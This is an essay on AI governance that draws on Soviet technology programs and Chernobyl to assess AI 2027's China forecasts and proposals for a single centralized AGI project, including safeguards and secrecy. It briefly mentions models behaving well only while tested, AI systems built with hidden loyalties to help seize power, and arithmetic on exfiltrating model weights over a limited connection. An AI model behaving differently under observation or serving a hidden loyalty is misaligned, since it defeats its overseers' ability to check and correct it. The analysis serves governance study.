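In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems in steps about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. The release surprised many investors, who had assumed that American chip restrictions would keep Chinese developers much further behind. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. According to a Stanford report that Futurism covered, R1 briefly matched the top American model that February, and in March 2026 the American lead on performance rankings was 2.7 percent.

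DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. The 2024 State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, had predicted that an open-source model would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests. Commentators who treated R1 as the achievement of a state program were also mistaken, because DeepSeek was a privately funded company.

| Subject | What many outsiders expected | What happened | Role of secrecy |
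|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles, 1957–1961 | Several hundred by 1961 | Four to 25 | Made boasts hard to check |
| Soviet economy, from 1961 | Larger than the American one by 1984 to 1997 | Never overtook it | Some; growth also slowed |
| Soviet cybernetics, 1962 | A computer-run economy | No national network | Little |
| Fifth Generation, 1983 | A Japanese lead in computing | Few users | None |
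| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 | A decade or more of work | A test in four years | Hid the project's progress |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | An end to them under a treaty | The largest such program in history | Hid the program for years |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | A wide Chinese lag | Near parity for a time | Little |

Secrecy led to overestimates when outsiders knew a program existed but could not count its output, and to underestimates when a state hid the program itself. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its campaign to collect Western technology until the Farewell documents exposed it.

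The Soviets also overestimated the American biological weapons program. President Nixon had publicly ended it in 1969, but Soviet leaders believed the United States was ahead and would cheat on the treaty, which was one reason they cheated themselves. A government used to keeping secrets may not believe another government's public statements.

Like famous programs, famous errors are a biased sample, so the table shows how forecasts fail, but not how often.

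### AI 2027 and the Chinese development zone

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast specific enough to check. It gives a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In its scenario, China's leader begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, and companies immediately start sharing ideas. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent.

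In the story, China also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on its east coast, with a huge data center for DeepCent. By mid-2026 the DeepCent group uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone.

The numerical forecasts for mid-2026 were good. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that China would lag by about six months. Estimates made in 2026 mostly run from six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) gives nine as the upper figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

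They also expected China to have the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips, twice as many as a year earlier. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst for the newsletter ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing, and got about 2.7 million. In a companion piece, a colleague estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies needed for their workloads, and got about 2.8 million. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished, though the colleague warned that both could contain errors that cancelled out. Because the first figure includes compute rented abroad, the number of chips inside China would be somewhat lower.

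The forecast that China would have 12 percent of the world's AI compute also looks close. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much as China, which would give China 12.5 percent if no other country had any. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world total, so a seven-to-one ratio would give China at least 10 percent.

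The political part of the forecast has not come true, as far as outsiders can tell. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site had used about 11 percent of all Ascend 910C chips made by August 2026. Its compute equals about 81,000 H100s, only 3 percent of the ChinaTalk total. They searched China's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. In *AI 2027*, China gains about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in a year, and the zone receives 80 percent of new chips, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents a month. That is more compute each month than Horinger had accumulated nearly three years after land clearing began.

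Chinese data centers also have many owners. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators. ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, uses about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all of what it uses. State telephone companies own about a third, but they lease space to competing customers.

Chinese AI companies are still competing hard with each other. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes price wars that began when ByteDance cut the price of its model by 99 percent in May 2024. DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut permanent two years later. Companies offer millions to hire away each other's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments back their own preferred firms. Anhui province's AI plan justifies investment as a way to compete with other regions, not as a matter of national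 security. Lin is arguing against the view that Beijing controls everything, but the price cuts and rival provincial investments are documented. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism".

In December 2026 the founder of the AI company MiniMax gave its new model, M4, 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited compute (Chi and Xu 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). A national pool of chips would presumably have helped him. State media are still urging chipmakers and AI model companies to cooperate more closely (Chen 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). The closest match to the forecast merger is an alliance of chip and satellite companies that Beijing organized to build data centers in orbit (Morales 2026, *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers*).

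There also seems to be no public report of an AI campus at Tianwan. In April 2026 China was still "exploring" nuclear power for AI, according to *China explores nuclear power to drive AI* (Ma and Chen, 2026).

The zone most likely does not exist. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it would be at least a year from having enough chips to fill it, so a half-empty site would have fitted their forecast. But by mid-2026 it was supposed to have enough power for the world's largest single cluster, and construction on that scale is hard to hide. At Horinger, Epoch AI could date each building from satellite images, and the local government announced when one was complete. None of this rules out a hidden program, since companies could share ideas without leaving anything a satellite could photograph.

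Beijing could still make the decision later. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. At that speed, events that the story placed 15 months after publication would take 23 months, until around March 2027. But a political decision need not keep pace with AI benchmarks, and nothing reported so far suggests that Beijing is about to make this one.

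FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), by one of the forecasters who worked on the original timelines, called China "noticeably absent" and took this as evidence that it would play a smaller role. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months later, so a quiet year was weak evidence about Chinese technical ability. It was better evidence that China had not centralized its research.

Kokotajlo and colleagues made the same kind of error as the missile analysts. They successfully extended trends in chips and performance, but then assumed that a government would respond with a crash program. A story has to choose one course of events, though, and they did not claim to be sure of this one. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still lists as open a similar forecast that the American government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

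### Six questions for a forecaster

A useful forecast starts with an event that people can later check. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would match Claude Fable by March 2027, defining a match as a score of at least 160 on a combined index of AI benchmarks. In April 2026 its forecasters had expected an open-source model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos around December 15, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. A Sentinel reader asked whether the threshold had changed between the two forecasts. Small changes in wording can change a probability greatly, so forecasters should fix the threshold and the date before looking at the evidence.

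The next step is to estimate how often comparable programs have succeeded, and then adjust that estimate with these questions:

1. Is the target known? Levin and Maas argue that a crash program works once researchers have divided the goal into problems that many people can work on at once. In their example, even 40 percent of American national income would probably not have produced an atomic bomb between 1932 and 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend it on.
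2. What can the program copy? Published papers, downloadable models and the answers of foreign models all shorten a lag. They help much less with taking the lead.
3. How much compute, and how many skilled people, does the program itself control? A national total can mislead. ByteDance's data centers add to China's capacity but do not help DeepSeek.
4. Do several teams compete, and can one continue if another fails? The M-40 succeeded partly because Kisunko had paid for a second computer.
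5. Who uses the product, and can they refuse it? A customer with a precise task can also tell officials when the product does not work.
6. What can outsiders see? They can photograph a data center, but not a private agreement to share research.

The third question has changed since Levin and Maas wrote in 2020. They took 0.4 percent of American national income, about $80 billion a year, as the scale of a Manhattan Project and thought private companies effectively could not spend that much. Four American companies now plan to spend $650 billion between them. A very large budget is no longer evidence that a state is in charge, and an $80 billion state program might not be the largest.

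The answer to the sixth question should determine how wide the estimate's range is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That gap is about half of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country. Published estimates of Chinese data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A forecaster should also separate what a state can do from what its leaders have decided to do, and look for evidence of the decision, such as orders, budgets and transfers of staff.

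Official silence is hard to interpret. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream Chinese outlets covered the report without mentioning its race to superintelligence between the United States and China. Officials may have ordered the omission, or cautious editors may have chosen it themselves. The study warns against reading too much into one case.

### A worked estimate

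Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a state-directed program will lead the frontier by some date. She then judges that the Soviet record in computing would be half as likely in a world where state-directed programs can lead as in a world where they cannot. By Bayes' rule, she halves the odds to 1 to 18, and the probability falls to 1/19, or about 5 percent.

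The factor of one half is a judgment, and there are good reasons to weaken it. The Soviet Union is a single case with many disadvantages at once, and writers tend to choose it as an example because they already know it failed. One way to discount the Soviet record is to raise the factor to a power *w* between 0 and 1, where *w* = 1 counts the record in full and *w* = 0 ignores it.

| Weight *w* | Factor | New odds | Probability of leading |
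|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 to 12.7 | 7.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1 to 10.7 | 8.5% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A weight between a quarter and a half seems reasonable, which gives a probability of about 7 to 9 percent.

The calculation also treats "such programs can lead" as if it meant "this program will lead". Suppose instead that the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that state-directed programs can lead, and a 20 percent chance that this one will if they can. Her starting estimate is still 10 percent. The Soviet record, even counted in full, lowers the 50 percent to 33 percent but does not affect the 20 percent, so her final estimate is 6.7 percent.

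Counting the same history several times is a more serious mistake. A forecaster who started with odds of 1 to 9 and halved them once for the copied IBM computers, again for the chips and again for the failed network would reach 1 to 72, or 1.4 percent. Those failures shared the same ministries, shortages and leaders, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. If she already used the Soviet record to set the starting odds, she should not halve them at all.

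## Proposals for a single safety-focused AI project, 2023 to 2026

The Soviet government centralized computing to catch up with the United States. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed centralizing the most advanced AI because they fear that competing companies will build systems nobody can control. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

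In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, an international consortium that would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so and share the benefits. The three did not try to show that governments would agree to such a ban.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different plans, all named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. Some proponents want a public laboratory as a counterweight to companies, some want an institute that tests companies' models, and some mainly want more compute in Europe. Centralizing AI development would take both a joint project to build the most advanced models and a requirement that companies stop building their own. Without that requirement, the new laboratory would start behind the companies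 and add one more competitor. CERN itself never had a monopoly, since American physicists ran rival accelerators.

Of these proposals, a single American project is the closest to a state program. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. She explains that, without nationalizing any company, the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing hardware for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether the law would allow this in practice.

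The commission wanted a single project to win a race, so such a project is not necessarily focused on safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares an American national project racing to build advanced AI with the present light regulation of companies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default. In their judgment, the risk of losing control is high in both cases. They think the national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They would rather have governments build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

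### Two plans that keep companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would have one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Under his scheme, described in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), a single country might own up to 20 percent of a company. The host government would regulate the company and could stop unsafe products, but would promise not to seize it. Bostrom hopes rival countries would be less hostile to a company they partly owned.

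Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than a national project. The Gini coefficient is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's people. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. The difference is fairly small, and the measure treats a citizen's stake and a shareholder's stake as the same, even though a poor American can vote for president but could buy almost no influence over a company.

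Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. In his example of a single company, governments might subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. That looks much like France's Plan Calcul, which also relied on one favored company.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them into data centers that both countries inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models there. Both governments would limit how capable the models could become and raise the limit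 together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when models roughly matched the most brilliant people, and spend about ten years using those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Plan A would centralize the rules and the location of the chips but leave several builders in competition. Soviet missile defense similarly combined one goal with two rival computer designers, and it worked. The obvious weakness is that the American government in the story makes only good decisions. Alexander acknowledges that this is a premise of the exercise and that only the other countries have to behave realistically.

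### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares one Western project with several in terms of racing, concentration of power and security. They define centralization as merging the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader, so strict rules for several companies do not count.

A single Western project could slow down for safety without a domestic rival overtaking it. Davidson and Hadshar expect this benefit to be smaller than it sounds, because teams inside the project could still race each other and a government could restrain several companies by law. Competition can also help safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A critic in the comments replied that companies had shared little safety research relevant to their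 products.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the Western compute might lengthen the American lead and let the project slow down later. But China might centralize too, or try to stop the project by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also struggle to pause it.

A single project has fewer security systems to break into and would get better protection from the government, but it would also be a more tempting target. One commenter used invented numbers to argue that theft is more likely with several projects. In this example, spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they split their effort among three, each attempt might succeed 33 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. Three projects would be safer than one only if each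 attempt succeeded less than about 21 percent of the time.

That calculation assumes the three attempts are independent. If all three companies used the same software and one flaw in it decided every attempt, the combined chance would be 33 percent, the same as for one company. A reply in the thread suggested that the American government could strongly protect two to five projects. The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that a single secret project would be safe from theft, since Soviet spies obtained its plutonium bomb design twice.

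Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor to spot and expose misconduct, and no commercial reason to sell the public its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. A small group inside could build hidden loyalties into the AI systems and use those systems to seize power. Officials could impose checks on the project and later remove them, but they couldn't as easily remove the pressure a company faces when it competes for customers.

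Their best guess is that centralization would probably do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain. They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, below 10 percent, and say a higher estimate might change their answer. Even *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that several developers may find it harder than a single project would to maintain high safety standards.

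Another comment makes the strongest safety argument for a single project, comparing building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among five projects is 23 percent. Someone who favored several projects replied that one responsible laboratory could also save the rest, for example by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it. If each of five laboratories has an independent 40 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent.

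Which calculation matters more depends on whether one success can make up for one disaster. The defender thought it could at present, but that it might not once AI became superhuman. A later commenter thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### Whether a slow project would be a safe one

One reader of the Forethought essay thought it had missed the most important consideration, that centralization would "massively slow down capabilities progress". Davidson and Hadshar had counted bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it could shrink the lead over China, but it could be an advantage to someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Davidson called that position reasonable, but did not favor bureaucracy that slowed everything down indiscriminately and made people less competent.

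The commenters then argued about historical examples. The Manhattan Project did not seem to have been slow, but almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it is weak evidence about merging existing competitors. Nuclear fusion was a closer comparison. According to one commenter, many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after funding was concentrated on the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device that Soviet physicists had invented. Another commenter suspected that fusion was hard and needed materials that did not yet exist, and that this difficulty led to the centralization rather than the reverse.

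The Soviet record gives some idea of which work a single AI project would slow down. Soviet state programs did best when they had a known target and a clear test of success. Making an existing kind of AI model larger fits that description fairly well. Safety research often does not, because nobody knows what a full solution would look like, and a capable model might behave well only while people are testing it. In Chulkov's model, a chain of officials approves most good proposals when they are familiar but few when they are hard to judge. Such a chain would probably do the most damage to unusual ideas, which safety research needs in large numbers. Capabilities research would also suffer, because it needs new ideas too.

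It matters which work slows down more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at present speeds dangerous AI is four years away and the safety research it requires will take five.

| Effect of centralization | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety research is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year too late |
| Both run at half speed | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years too late |
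| Capabilities at half speed, safety at 80 percent | 8 years | 6.25 years | 1.75 years to spare |
| Capabilities at 80 percent, safety at half speed | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years too late |

Slowing both equally prolongs the shortfall. The Soviet mechanisms could easily produce the second or fourth row, but an advocate of a slowdown needs the third. The table leaves out work outside the project, such as writing laws and training inspectors, which would benefit from any delay. Some safety research also cannot start until more capable models exist, so it could not get far ahead of them.

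Even in the third row, the safety research would come too late if a rival kept its present speed. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and nobody slows them, they reach the dangerous level in four years and eight months, more than three years before the American project and about a year and a half before the safety research is ready. Slower American development would slow them somewhat, since they learn from American models, but nobody has measured by how much.

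The AI Futures Project therefore relies on an agreement with China, and it also worries about going too slowly. China might secretly use the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss to build something dangerous, which the project thinks would take more than a decade. Treaties also collapse, and by Alexander's account the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it.

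A single project could pause to investigate a warning sign more easily than competing companies could, because it would have no domestic rival to lose ground to. But its leaders would have to choose to pause, and Soviet officials were rarely good at ending projects they had backed.

### The faults in the RBMK reactor

Nuclear power is a better guide to accidents than Soviet computing, because a computer that broke down in an accounts office seldom hurt anyone. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and ordinary water as a coolant. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised the agency's 1986 account, which had relied largely on what Soviet experts told it.

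The design had two serious faults. In an RBMK, water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil still more water. This effect grew stronger as operators pulled control rods out of the reactor. The rules set a minimum number of rods, measured as equivalents because some were only partly inserted.

The emergency shutdown system had the other fault. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly increased the reaction there. A full shutdown took 18 seconds. In some conditions, pressing the emergency button could cause a surge in power.

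Soviet authorities had warnings of both faults. After an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, they added the limits on rods to the regulations. Below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to keep the power evenly distributed. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post and so a weaker source, says that officials kept accidents such as Leningrad's secret even from the industry's managers and operators.

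Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the fault in the shutdown system. Engineers discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer told the other RBMK plants. He said he would change the design but did not, and the plants never adopted the operating restrictions he recommended. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, but at Chernobyl they occurred in almost every detail.

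The operators therefore had a rule but not the reason for it, and nobody had made the reactor's designers act on the warning they had. The rule was also hard to follow, because the equipment that calculated the number of rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. The IAEA's experts think the operators probably did not know the number during the critical part of the test.

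At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. A later report withdrew or softened several of the charges. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authority to disconnect the emergency cooling system. Soviet experts first acknowledged the shutdown fault internationally in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who approved it had warned him of serious political consequences.

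Nuclear operators can guard their fuel and still publish the details of every accident. According to the IAEA, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to extensive changes in training and procedures, but the Soviet Union did not act on its lessons. An AI project could likewise guard its models and tell everyone who uses them about every failure. Separating what to guard from what to publish would be harder than with reactors, because a full report on how someone got a model to help with a biological weapon might help the next person do it.

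### Guarding models and publishing research

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that developing AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. Only a few insiders with an interest in continuing would be looking for faults, and the public could not object to a seizure of power it knew nothing about. Secrecy would also deprive a government of independent advice, since the only experts who knew the facts would work for the developers it was trying to regulate.

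The main argument for secrecy is that anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run the model with enough computers. A Soviet engineer with a stolen chip still had to learn how to make it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may need their own government's help to stop determined governments from stealing weights.

These two positions are compatible, because a developer can secure the weights and publish nearly everything else. Plan A would let anyone read the algorithms, code and experiments but keep the weights inside guarded data centers. It would limit outgoing data from research centers to about one megabyte a second and let the public see a copy of everything that left.

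Alexander writes that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades. But at one megabyte a second, a thief who could use the whole connection would get a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days, and more than 600 terabytes in twenty years. The limit would work only if thieves could use just a small part of the connection, or if somebody noticed the theft. Publishing the outgoing data makes it more likely that someone would notice.

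Openness would spread algorithms to secret projects. Plan A very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47 percent if researchers worked at guarded sites and published only edited reports, and 14 percent if they could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. If these estimates are right, moderate secrecy prevents only a small part of the leaks, and strong secrecy requires conditions that few researchers would accept. Plan A also predicts that publication would weaken the race, since a company gains little from inventing an algorithm that its competitors can read the same day.

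Someone who wants AI to advance slowly has a reason to restrict the sharing of research. A commenter on Plan A argued that most progress in AI came from researchers giving their ideas away, and proposed criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods. Iaria and colleagues' study of the First World War gives some support to the claim about progress, since it found that scientists who lost access to the best foreign work produced less. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only Washington and Beijing knew about a very efficient new method, each could use it without the other finding out.

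Penalties for sharing would probably also slow safety research, at least the part that depends on the newest methods. The proposal would help only if it delayed capabilities much more than safety research, as in the third row of the table.

### Seven safeguards and the Soviet failures

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to limit the damage if the government creates a centralized American project, without arguing for or against one. She recommends seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts. Most of them address something that went wrong in the Soviet Union, though some would be easy to weaken.

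Technical staff would have to report dangerous capabilities every quarter, whenever effective compute (a measure that includes better algorithms) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, an American system that cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff at Soviet plants were told about the RBMK reactor's shutdown fault more than two years before the Chernobyl accident, so slow reporting was not the problem there. The plants had no deadline for the repair, and nobody had the power to close them if the designer missed it.

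Her procedure for dissent better addresses the Soviet failures. A panel with members from outside the objector's chain of command would have to resolve the complaint. The objector could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. When Kitov criticized the Soviet Defense Ministry, the ministry chose the generals who judged his report, and he lost his post.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Soviet factory directors lost their bonuses when production fell, so they had good reason not to interrupt production. An AI researcher with the right to stop a run might still keep quiet if pay or promotion depended on finishing it on time. Hastings-Woodhouse wants protection against retaliation but says less about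 rewards.

A project team would need permission at four points: before the main training run, after it, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. Each time, the team would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a board could approve that step only by a supermajority. At Chernobyl, the plant's own chief engineer could authorize disconnecting a safety system. Giving such decisions to a board outside the project's management would be a clear improvement, as long as managers could not approve exceptions between the board's reviews.

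Congress would give the board the power to make binding decisions, which the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology never had. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the American board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, where no more than three of the five members may come from one party. Political control would still be possible, because a president who had staked a reputation on the project could nominate loyal experts, and many of the qualified people might already work for the project.

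Hastings-Woodhouse also wants auditors to check whether the project follows its own rules, and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. In the 1930s the Soviet officials who paid for steam-powered aircraft relied on biased information from the teams they were funding. Independent auditors with technical training would have helped. The risk estimates are more doubtful because, as she acknowledges, nobody has a reliable method for making them. If a low estimate allowed work to continue, everyone on the project would have a reason to want one.

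A geopolitics division would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for events such as the theft of a model, a military threat or an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. It would need to distinguish what a rival can build from what the rival's leaders have ordered, even though a frightening estimate might bring the division more money. American missile analysts confused the two in the late 1950s. The division also seems a poor place to plan against an internal power grab, since its own superiors might be attempting it.

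The proposed research on verification most directly addresses the risk that a rival will not slow down. A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into chips. This research would need less secrecy than the main project, so foreign scientists could take part. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons program after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. An American project that agreed to pause without a way to check whether other countries were complying would take a similar risk.

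The last safeguard covers AI systems that do AI research. The board would limit their authority, and the project would prepare a list of safety problems for them in advance. The Soviet Union had nothing like this, but its factories tended to produce whatever officials could count. A project's leaders could count gains in capability more easily than gains in safety, so an automated research program might drift toward capabilities unless someone reserved part of its compute for safety.

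None of the seven safeguards would preserve an independent competitor or let users switch to another supplier. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety, which resembles Kisunko's decision to order two computers for missile defense. But the project's single leadership could close any of those teams.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a narrower project that would do only the main training and safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Users would regain some choice, but every company would still depend on one supplier, as Soviet computer designers depended on one ministry for their chips.
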